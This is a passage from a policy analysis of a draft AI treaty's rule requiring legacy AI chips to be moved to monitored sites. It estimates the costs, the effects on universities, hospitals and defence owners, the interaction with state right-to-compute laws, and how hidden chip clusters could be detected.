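If the average small cluster has 100 H100-equivalents, governments would have to move between 5,000 and 21,000 clusters. The total would reach 22% of world capacity only if no neocloud or Chinese company had any large sites, and it could exceed 22% only if the large companies keep far more of their chips in small clusters than seems likely. Clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, for which the draft has no general rule, would add an unknown amount.

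The estimate is complicated by the fact that a single new server can exceed the draft's limit. A server with eight H100s is below the limit, but one with eight B200s is equivalent to about 20 H100s and would be above it. As businesses replace old servers with new ones, more of them will own a covered cluster even if they don't increase their number of servers.

Most moves would be within the United States or China. About 72% of the AI capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The rest of the world would have less to move, but a small country might have no suitable site and would need to build one or send its chips abroad.

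### How quickly old chips lose importance

Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, and about 0.9 million of the older A100s since the start of 2022, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The H100s and H200s made up about 21% of world capacity at the end of 2025, and the A100s only 1.4%. World capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the share held by H100s and H200s would have fallen to about 8%, and that of A100s to about 0.5%.

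This growth reduces the problem only if the new chips have trustworthy mechanisms, and so far they mostly add to the ungoverned stock. When capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of it is less than a year old, and a government that delayed confinement by a year could have well over twice as much hardware to confine. If every new chip were governable from a certain date and growth continued at that rate, ungoverned chips would make up 38% of capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three.

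Their absolute number, which is what matters under the draft treaty, would fall much more slowly. Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates. Sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024, so owners would retire that quarter's chips between late 2027 and late 2030. They may keep them even longer. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave would retire nothing in 2026, because demand for older chips remained strong.

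Frontier developers stop using a chip sooner than other customers do. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The H100, released in 2022, is now about that old. A proposal that limits only frontier training could therefore soon exempt small clusters of H100s.

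Resale could make consolidation harder in the meantime. When a hyperscaler replaces its H100s, it may sell them to universities, small companies and dealers. Chips that could have stayed in a monitored site would then be spread across clusters that have to move. A government that expects to confine legacy chips would save money by restricting resale to declared sites before large owners start selling their H100s.

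### What a move would cost

The costs below are for a cluster of 1,000 H100s in 125 servers, and for the university's 64 chips in eight servers. Two of the inputs come from market data:

- **Rent.** Epoch AI assumed that an H100 rented for $2 an hour in 2025. With that figure and $3 for newer chips, it estimated CoreWeave's revenue at $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion. In 2023 the price was about $5.
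- **Power.** Koopmanschap and Barten allow one megawatt for 1,000 H100s. The CoreWeave figure of 1,472 watts per chip gives almost 1.5 megawatts, and a host has to supply that much.

Hosting prices vary by region and contract, but construction costs give a lower limit. Epoch AI puts the cost of land, buildings and utility works at $12 billion per gigawatt, or $12,000 per kilowatt of computing equipment. An investor who wanted a 10% annual return over 15 years would have to charge about $130 per kilowatt per month, plus the cost of staff and maintenance. The example uses an illustrative price of $200, which excludes electricity because the owner would have to buy it in either place.

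The remaining inputs are also illustrative. Packing, insured transport and reinstallation cost $50,000 per move plus $2,000 per server. Seals, cameras and power sensors cost $50,000 plus $1,200 per server. Adapting the software for remote use takes two engineers three months for the large cluster and one engineer two months for the small one, at $300,000 per engineer per year. Round-the-clock inspectors at the new site, which holds 10,000 chips, cost $300 per chip per year.

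Two weeks offline costs the large cluster 1,000 × 24 × 14 = 336,000 chip-hours, worth $672,000 at $2 an hour.

| First-year cost | 1,000 H100s | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, transport and reinstallation | $300,000 | $66,000 |
| Two weeks offline | $672,000 | $43,000 |
| Adapting software | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring equipment | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| A year's hosting | $3,533,000 | $226,000 |
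| Share of inspectors | $300,000 | $19,000 |
| **Total** | **$5.2 million** | **$464,000** |
| **Total per chip** | **$5,200** | **$7,200** |

Hosting accounts for more than two-thirds of the cost of moving the large cluster, and doubling the transport bill would add only 6% to the total. If the chips drew only one megawatt, the total would fall to about $4 million. Keeping the chips offline for six weeks instead of two would add $1.3 million. Each extra dollar in the rental price per chip-hour would add $336,000 to the cost of two weeks offline.

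Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 at $25,000. If used ones sold for 60% of that, the large cluster would be worth $15 million, and the first year's costs would equal about a third of its value. At 40%, the costs would equal half the cluster's value. At 20%, they would slightly exceed its full value, and the owner would do better to sell the chips to someone who already had space.

The added cost depends on how much the owner saves by leaving its current space. A company that rents the space could end its lease, and would then mainly pay the one-off costs of about $1.3 million. A university that keeps its servers in a basement it owns would save very little by moving them out.

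The small cluster's one-off costs come to about $3,400 per chip, compared with $1,300 for the large one. A moving crew, a building survey and an engineer's time cost almost as much for eight servers as for several dozen. Governments could reduce the difference by collecting chips from many small owners at once and giving those owners standard software for remote access.

Older chips are the least worthwhile to move. An A100 does less than a third as much computing as an H100 but takes up as much room in a truck. Based on rated power, it also uses about 80% more electricity for the same amount of computing. Many owners would probably hand in their A100s for destruction if a government offered even a small payment.

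At these costs per chip, the first-year total for 0.5 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents would be about $3 billion to $15 billion worldwide. This estimate is probably too high, because newer chips need much less space and power for the same capacity. For comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Space could be a bigger obstacle than money. The relocated chips would need roughly 0.4 to 3 gigawatts, depending on their number and age, while the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that even the fastest builders need most of two years to turn empty land into a large working data center. To meet the draft treaty's 120-day deadline, governments would have to find room in existing buildings.

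### When moving saves money

How much consolidation saves on oversight depends on what inspectors have to do. After the first year, a relocated chip costs about $3,800 a year in hosting and inspection, while keeping inspectors at a cluster's existing site around the clock costs $3 million a year. Moving the cluster is therefore cheaper if it has fewer than about 780 chips, or about 1,450 if closing the old room saves half the hosting cost. The draft's threshold of 1,000 chips falls between these figures, so it is a reasonable choice if inspectors must be present constantly.

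Inspecting the university's 64 chips through occasional visits would cost a small fraction of what moving them would. A visit every two months on average would give inspectors a 95% chance of arriving during a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If each visit took two inspectors two days, including travel, the annual cost would be about $33,000, or $500 per chip. The 1,000-chip cluster would need a visit every four days for the same chance, but the annual cost per chip would still be about $500.

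Governments would therefore save money by leaving small clusters where they are, but only if inspectors could reliably recognise a forbidden run when they arrived, which they can't yet do with legacy chips. Under the same assumptions, inspecting thousands of clusters of 100 chips each would also require between about 900 and 3,600 inspectors.

Shared sites could also make better use of the hardware. Suppose ten laboratories each own 64 chips and use them 30% of the time. On average, 192 of the 640 chips are busy. A shared pool that kept its chips busy 80% of the time, the rate Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave, could do the same work with 240 chips. The laboratories could sell the other 400 and save about $1.4 million a year in hosting costs. They would have to wait when several had deadlines in the same week, and they would save nothing if each reserved its servers for itself.

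A single laboratory could either host its chips or sell them and rent. Renting 64 H100s all year at $2 an hour would cost $1.12 million. Hosting its own would cost about $245,000 a year after the first year, plus electricity. A laboratory that used its chips less than about a fifth of the time would pay less by renting, even without counting the money from the sale.

Under the draft treaty, governments might not need to move as many chips, because a ban on large training runs would leave part of the biggest developers' capacity idle. Governments could offer small owners time on idle chips in monitored buildings and pay them to give up their own. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and that year it devoted about half its computing to research and training and the rest to serving users. Half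 of that capacity, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds the lower estimate for all the small clusters in the world.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so remote access works for very demanding customers. But they have large engineering teams and can negotiate their own contracts, while a small laboratory would have to accept whatever terms the provider offered.

### Fewer providers and higher prices

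The hyperscalers' share of AI computing capacity rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they bought all the capacity that smaller owners had to relocate, their share would rise to between 73% and 80%. Letting the smaller owners keep their chips and pay only for hosting would avoid much of this increase.

Vetting would favour large providers. Suppose a provider spent $1 million a year on customer checks, records and security audits. If it had 1,000 H100s, rented 80% of the time, it would have to add about 14 cents, or 7%, to its hourly price per chip, compared with a seventh of a cent if it had 100,000. Small providers already pay more for their hardware. Epoch AI cites an industry estimate that hyperscalers get servers 5% to 10% cheaper than neoclouds. A licensing authority could offset some of the disadvantage by charging fees in proportion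 to size and supplying shared tools for identity checks.

Owning chips also protects customers against high prices, because they can stop renting if a provider charges too much. Confinement would remove that option for anyone who needed a covered cluster. If prices rose 10%, a laboratory renting 64 H100s year-round would pay an extra $112,000 a year, and within two years the extra rent would equal the one-off cost of moving its own chips.

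Changing provider is a weaker protection. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, partly because technical obstacles and charges for moving data discouraged customers from switching. Its investigation covered cloud services in general, but AI customers face the same obstacles. Copying a petabyte of training data over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes more than nine days, and the customer may also have to rewrite software that depends on the old provider's tools. Under confinement, governments would have good reason to ban exit charges and require providers to support common formats.

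### Larger targets

AI computing is already concentrated in a few places. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the five largest have about 4.9 million. Those five hold roughly a tenth of world capacity if the world total has reached 50 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two Amazon sites held about half of the company's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Moving the small clusters would add only a few percent to the capacity in large sites.

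The change would be much greater for the small owners. Suppose each building independently has a 1% chance of losing power on a given day. If ten laboratories have their own buildings, two or more will lose power on the same day about 0.4% of the time. If they share a building, all ten will stop together on 1% of days. The average amount of lost computing is the same, but no laboratory is still running to help the others. A burglar or hacker who got into the shared building might also reach every tenant's models and data, although a professional site would probably have better guards and locks than a university basement.

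Gathering chips in one place also makes a large violation easier for anyone who controls the site. A cluster of 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone, but a hundred such clusters could reach it together in 28 hours if they shared a building and fast connections. Inspectors would have to keep the tenants' networks separate and check that nobody connected them.

Governments can limit these risks by keeping the shared sites no larger than necessary. Enlarging a site from 10,000 chips to 100,000 would put ten times as much hardware in one place and save only $270 per chip per year on permanent inspection, about 7% of the annual cost of hosting and inspecting a relocated chip. If each site held about 10,000 H100-equivalents, governments would need between 50 and 210 sites worldwide to hold all the chips that had to move.

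## What would happen to owners who run chips on their own premises?

Confinement would be hardest on owners who keep AI chips in their own buildings, because many of them bought hardware to avoid depending on someone else's. Most could still use their chips remotely, but some defence users could not, and many universities could do so only if someone else paid the monthly hosting bill.

### Who the owners are

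The largest on-premise owners would have to change the least. State of AI's *Compute Index* puts Tesla's Cortex cluster at about 66,000 H100-equivalents, far above the draft treaty's minimum size for letting chips stay where they are. Tesla would have to admit inspectors but could leave its machines in place.

Universities publish more about their chips than most other owners do. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* reports a total of more than 5,000 GPUs, with over 1,000 reserved for the university's generative AI center. Harvard's Kempner Institute announced that it would add 424 H200s to its 384 H100s and 144 A100s, for a total of about 850 H100-equivalents. Its 192 new workstation cards would bring that total close to 1,000. The draft's appendix would require clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move.

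Linköping's Berzelius system in Sweden is smaller, with 752 A100s, or about 240 H100-equivalents. Public research centres in France and Singapore have hundreds of A100s each. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster with 880 GPUs from four generations, including 24 H100s, which alone would bring it under the rule.

Even a humanities department could own a covered cluster. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) lists 12 H200s at the cluster's main site in Graz, Austria. They are no faster than 12 H100s, but their combined 1,692 gigabytes of memory exceeds the draft's limit of 1,280.

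Hospitals, banks and armed forces rarely disclose how many AI chips they own. Small AI companies are also hard to count, but a single purchase can put one over the threshold. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) cites a $600,000 quote for a server with eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s. Very few individuals own that much hardware, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

### Why they do not rent

In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no cloud budget. Some of them may not have wanted one, since university clusters are often free to their users. But under confinement, they would need either a cloud budget or a free allocation elsewhere.

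Prices also depend heavily on the provider. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on a research assistant for scientists, reports that on-demand H100s in September 2026 cost about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and $7 to $11 from the largest providers. Renting 64 H100s for a year would therefore cost $1.1 million to $2 million from specialist clouds and $3.9 million to $6.2 million from the largest providers. The university in the earlier example paid about $2 million for its 64 chips. Long contracts usually cost less than on-demand rental, but a laboratory that depends on successive grants may be unable to commit to one.

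People who can pay for the chips cannot always get them. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025) compared cloud services using V100s, which were three generations old, because it could not get 256 recent GPUs from any provider. Supply was still tight in May 2026, when CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) warned that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists.

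Hospitals and banks tend to run chips on their own premises because they hold records that they do not want outsiders to handle, and because they need their systems to work when a supplier fails. EU banks, for example, must have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. That plan is harder to write if the bank is not allowed to move the work back to its own building.

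### The choices under a confinement rule

An owner above the threshold would have up to five choices, depending on what the authority allowed.

| Choice | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the existing site | Title, custody and direct use | Privacy from inspectors, freedom to rearrange the machines | Owner for security; authority for inspections, unless it charges fees |
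| Move the chips and keep title | Title and remote use | Custody, and use during the move | Owner, unless the government subsidises hosting |
| Sell to an approved host | The sale price | Title and guaranteed access | Host pays for the chips; former owner pays rent |
| Reduce holdings below the threshold | Direct use of the remaining chips | The surplus chips and the ability to run larger jobs | Owner, less whatever the surplus fetches |
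| Have the chips destroyed | Space, power and any compensation | The hardware and its spare parts | Owner, unless the government buys the chips first |

Licensing disrupts these owners least, but it lets outside inspectors into their buildings. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify how private companies use their chips and how the verifiers would protect what they learned. They expect companies to resist even if the information collected reveals nothing private. Their article concerns monitoring by the chips themselves, but a bank, for example, would have at least as much reason to worry about an inspector with a camera and a power sensor.

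An owner who sells would face a poor market, because only approved hosts could buy whole clusters and thousands of owners might be selling in the same few months. *DumpsterCluster* notes that second-hand prices for H100s and A100s already fluctuate. A government could set a minimum price by offering to buy the chips itself. Scher and colleagues think that storage and compensation programmes could account for a large fraction of domestic consolidation, but they do not specify a price.

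Shrinking a cluster to fit within the limit looks like the easiest option for owners, but the draft's wording may prohibit it. A company with three eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the limit if it gave up one. An owner of H200s could keep only nine chips, because ten would exceed the memory limit. The draft bans breaking up a cluster to escape the rule. Read literally, this prohibits the H100 owner from selling its third server, even to an approved host. Negotiators could fix the problem by allowing owners to shrink a cluster if the surplus goes to a declared site or is certified as destroyed.

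Supervised destruction makes most sense for chips that are broken or too old to be worth moving, but it would also prevent some useful reuse. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that two German universities, Paderborn and Fulda, let students learn on decommissioned systems. Under the draft, retired AI chips count as working ones, so a teaching cluster above the threshold would need the same monitoring as any other.

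### Is remote access "overly onerous"?

Scher and colleagues do not think using relocated chips remotely would be "overly onerous" for small owners, because cloud computing already works that way.

The comparison is fair on technical grounds. Academics already submit jobs to shared clusters from their desks, and few care which room the machine is in. A host 500 kilometres away adds only about five milliseconds to a round trip, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. An owner who keeps title to the chips also avoids rental prices and does not have to compete with other customers for them.

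But cloud customers chose remote access, so their experience shows only that it suits people who wanted it. On-premise owners are disproportionately people who did not want it, and whether it would suit them too depends on why they kept their chips on site.

### Patient data that must stay in the building

A hospital might use 24 H100s to read scans and summarise patient records, under agreements with patients and research partners that require the records to stay on its premises. American health privacy law does not generally require this, since a hospital may give records to a cloud company that signs a contract accepting the legal duties. Often a hospital's own promises or a local rule keeps the records on site. A government could override some of these, but patients who had agreed to one arrangement might reasonably object to another.

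Sending the data to a remote host would break the promise, so the hospital would have to keep some chips. Sixteen H100s would give it quite a lot of capability. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on two H100s, so the hospital could hold eight copies, although each needs some spare memory to run.

The hospital could also adapt that model to its own records. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a billion tokens of medical notes would require:

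6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the amount that would need approval, and 16 H100s could finish it in about seven and a half hours at the speed assumed earlier. The 16-chip allowance would therefore make remote access unnecessary for many hospitals.

A research hospital that trains large models from scratch would need its site licensed. The draft treaty would let its technical body make exceptions for medical technology, but these concern the size of training runs and would not exempt the chips from monitoring. Inspectors would also have supervised access to the training data for any run that needed approval. Scher and colleagues include access logs and limits on copying to protect health information, but a hospital that had promised not to show the records to anyone would still have to break that promise.

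Encrypted computation might let a hospital use hosted chips without revealing its records to the host. One of the two main methods is confidential computing, which some cloud providers already sell. The H100 supports it at close to normal speed for many jobs, but work spread over many chips is harder to protect, and older A100s do not offer it. The host also has physical access to the machine. That kind of access makes on-chip limits unreliable against an owner, and here it would leave the owner's data exposed to the host.

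The other way, homomorphic encryption, computes on data without decrypting it, so even a host who took the chip apart could not read the data. It is far too slow for most large models. If it slowed the work a thousandfold, a one-second answer would take almost 17 minutes.

Both methods also hide the work from inspectors, who would have to rely on power readings, network traffic and chip-hours. Neither method helps if a rule requires records to stay on the owner's premises. Encryption may satisfy a promise not to disclose the records, but they would still be on a host's server.

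### An air-gapped defence system

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, so nobody can attack it or steal from it over the internet. Suppose a defence laboratory uses 200 H100s on such a system to analyse classified sensor data. Ordinary remote access would require the connection that the laboratory built the system to avoid, so the claim that cloud customers already use chips remotely does not help in this case.

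The laboratory could move the chips to another secure building and run a dedicated encrypted line to it. Amazon and Microsoft already operate separate cloud regions for classified US government work, so a domestic rule that used security-cleared hosts and inspectors could work for some defence users. A system on a ship, or one whose security rules forbid any outside line, would have to stay where it was.

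An international agreement raises a harder problem, because the inspectors might be Chinese. Article VII of the draft allows verification to vary with a site's sensitivity and how likely it is to be used for AI. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during inspections. Scher and colleagues point out that a military data center may exceed the threshold while doing work unrelated to AI. They also expect that armed forces may want no monitoring at all.

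One option is to put slow power sensors on the supply cables and connect them to a sealed box. Once a day, the box would send a single "pass" or "fail" over a link that can only carry data out. Each government would worry that the other had rigged the box, so they could build a batch together, take apart a random sample and install the rest. The foreign government would still need assurance that every power cable passed through a sensor, which would be hard to provide without letting someone search the room.

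A complete exemption would be dangerous. The 200 H100s could reach the draft's threshold for banned training, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 58 days, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably hide the project at a military site, where the claim to privacy is strongest. Other countries may also consider it unfair to have different rules for different sites, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A defence ministry would be unlikely to accept the draft's last resort of switching off the chips if it depended on them, so sensitive sites could become one of the hardest parts of a treaty to negotiate.

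### A university cluster bought with a one-off grant

The university laboratory with 64 H100s has no secrets that would prevent a move, but it would struggle to pay for space and electricity at a data center. The grant that paid for the chips has run out, and the university currently covers the basement and the electricity from its general budget.

If the cluster moved, the laboratory would be billed for those hidden costs. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the laboratory would need $464,000 in the first year and about $245,000 in each later year, or $954,000 over three years. The three-year total excludes electricity and is almost half of what the chips cost.

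Subsidised electricity, one of the incentives that Scher and colleagues suggest, would not solve this. The cluster would draw about 94 kilowatts at full load, which would cost $82,000 a year at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about a quarter of the combined bill for power, hosting and inspection, so the government would have to pay for the hosting too.

The laboratory could sell the chips instead. At the resale price of $15,000 each assumed earlier, they would bring in $960,000, enough to rent 64 H100s for about ten months at $2 an hour each. If the laboratory used them only 30% of the time, the money would last almost three years at that price, or ten months at $7 an hour.

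Grant rules can make this worse. A US agency that paid for equipment may be entitled to a share of the proceeds when a university sells it. Universities also generally charge overhead on cloud services but not on equipment, so at a 50% overhead rate, $100 of rented computing would use $150 of a grant. Funders would have to waive or rewrite these rules before confinement began.

A free allocation on a national system would avoid the cash problem. The astronomers in *AquiLLM* ran their assistant on an H100 in Jetstream2, an American research cloud, through a grant-funded programme and paid no cloud charges, but they needed only one chip. National programmes have also mostly served large institutions. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023. A government that confined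 university chips would need to buy enough capacity and reserve time for smaller colleges.

Leaving the cluster in the basement may be cheaper than moving it. An authority could offer an on-site certificate to small operators who install seals, a camera and power sensors, keep records of their jobs and accept unannounced visits. With the earlier figures, the equipment would cost $60,000 and visits every two months would cost $33,000 a year. The three-year total would be $159,000, a sixth of the cost of moving.

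The weakness of this arrangement is that inspectors cannot yet reliably recognise a forbidden run on legacy chips. The certificate could compensate by limiting the connections between the laboratory's eight servers. An eight-chip server working alone would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and an inspector would mainly have to check the cabling. The laboratory could no longer train one model across all 64 chips, which may have been the reason it bought them. It could either accept that limit or move the chips off its premises.

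Certifying universities would not take many inspectors. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* identified 87 academic clusters in the country. If two inspectors visited each cluster six times a year, for two days each time, the work would occupy about ten full-time inspectors. Many of these clusters probably have too few AI chips to need a certificate, although the largest would need more frequent visits.

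Certified university clusters would not make up a growing part of the problem either. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), a study of more than 50 institutions, found that university computing capacity was growing by about 18% a year and industry's by about 78%. At those rates, university capacity shrinks by about a third each year relative to industry's. The draft treaty would still cover these clusters, but a rule aimed only at the largest training runs could exempt nearly all of them.

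### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have considered laws that would make it harder to impose any of these choices. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, SB 212, in 2025. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* notes that the law also contains safety requirements. ALEC, which promotes model laws to state legislators, has since published its own version.

New Hampshire tried to follow in 2026 with HB 1124. The text published by the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance bases the right to own or use computing resources on the state constitution's protections for property, free expression and privacy. ALEC explains that any restriction on that right would have to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The government would have to prove that a restriction met this standard.

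The bill did not become law. Citizens Count, which tracks New Hampshire legislation, lists it as sent for interim study, with a Senate vote dated May 14. A proposed constitutional amendment stating that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed" also failed that year, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. Ohio legislators had considered a similar bill in 2025, and the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, urged them in testimony to define "compelling governmental interest" more clearly, as Montana had.

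These state laws could not block a federal confinement rule, because valid federal law overrides state law. Tech Policy Press reports that a December 2025 executive order listed state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among those the federal government should not override, but Congress could still override them. Owners ordered to move or surrender their chips could seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise lawmakers to prepare for legal challenges before they restrict AI, because a successful challenge could invalidate the restriction.

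A right-to-compute law would matter more if a state wanted to license sites itself, or if the federal government needed the state's help. The federal government cannot order state police to search for chips, but local officials would be best placed to find small clusters in basements. A state with Montana's standard that tried to confine chips would have to explain why a small owner must move them if regular inspections would be enough. Its case would be much stronger if it had first offered that owner an on-site certificate.

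## Which chips and sites would escape?

Certificates, hosting contracts and inspections work only for chips whose location the authority knows. The law may cover a hidden cluster, but the authority cannot enforce it there. Some clusters would stay off the register because the rule exempts them, they are in countries that never joined, or their owners conceal them.

### Why the search is likely to fail first

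Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that someone must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. They divide the work into keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips.

They expect governments to manage monitored chips even under a very low training limit, because inspectors deal with each chip on site and can shut down the whole building if necessary. New chips are also manageable because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could track what these companies ship or, at worst, halt production. A lower limit would make both tasks more expensive, but not impossible.

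Searching also gets harder as the limit falls, because the clusters that matter become smaller and leave fainter traces, and more buildings could hold one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two tasks do. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began, so the search problem mainly concerns legacy chips. Yet the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared concentrate on chips already under monitoring.

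### What is visible from outside

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is the best outward sign of what a building contains. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how that sign fades with size, allowing one kilowatt per H100:

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Similar buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
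| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small outdoor condensers | Almost any commercial building |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. But 100 H100s and their cooling fit into a 12-metre shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have air conditioning that looks much like that cooling from above.

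The main evidence on which data centers escape detection comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every annotated data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might begin to fail anywhere between roughly 3,200 and 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

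Searching a country for data centers is also harder than recognising one in a picture. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads in a search of a million buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that ordinary satellite photographs work best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and that analysts may miss even those without a prior clue because the buildings can look generic.

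Overhead images are much more useful once someone knows where to look. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, where the company had been offered permits for 15. Buying images is a smaller obstacle than interpreting them. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million.

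Other sensors could narrow the search. Scher and Thiergart suggest instruments that detect underground construction, as well as infrared images, since a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. Electricity records would show a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every site with an unusually high load, including aluminium smelters, to make sure nobody had converted them into data centers. A load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among those of ordinary businesses.

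All of this assumes an owner who is not trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They roughly cap the largest possible hidden cluster at the number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner, which they estimate at about a million. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think intelligence services can probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The two views are compatible, because a government could find 99 of 100 such sites and still be unable to show that there wasn't another. In 28 hours, the site it missed could complete a training run that the draft treaty would ban.

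### Records and people

Governments don't have to see a building to learn that it exists. Someone sold the chips, someone installed them, and someone maintains the cooling. In an appendix to their draft, Scher and colleagues rate the methods a government could use on its own territory:

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
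| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |
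| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Somewhat | – | – | – |

These ratings are the judgment of Scher and colleagues, and nobody has tested the methods in a real search for AI chips. The ratings still support the idea that paperwork and police work would have to take over at around 1,000 chips, where satellites fail.

Mandatory reporting has the top rating at every size, but an owner who wants to hide will not report. Comparing the reports with sales records can help officials find such owners. A company that bought 200 H100s and declared none would have to explain where they went. The comparison works less well after a few resales, because the manufacturer knows only its own customers. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the suppliers of other data center equipment, since a large cluster needs many specialised parts besides chips.

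The ratings change when one government is checking another. Scher and colleagues then consider whistleblowers very useful for clusters of every size, because they can reveal what foreign inspectors could not otherwise learn. Interviews become less useful, and sting operations are ruled out because they would violate the other country's sovereignty. Sales records become very useful even for the smallest clusters, partly because a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

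A whistleblower is more likely to expose a hidden site when more people know about it. If each person involved has an independent 2% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 people (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and 18% with ten. A hidden cluster of 100 chips might need only a few people, and a government could choose them for their loyalty. Rewards might make employees of private companies more likely to report. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of the export rules.

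### Clusters below the threshold

The draft treaty deliberately exempts sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Their owners can run existing models, including powerful ones that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their proposed limit as of mid-2025, and accept that governments cannot stop people from using those already released. A site rule can restrict the training of new models, but it does little to control the use of models that fit on a few exempt chips.

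Small clusters matter more if developers can combine them. The draft forbids this, but officials would have to notice that the clusters were linked. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could spread training over many sites, each too small to register, and exceed every limit that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed. The method wastes computing power, and the waste rises steeply for the largest runs. The conclusion comes from a simulation based on much smaller experiments, so the exact figures for frontier-scale training are uncertain.

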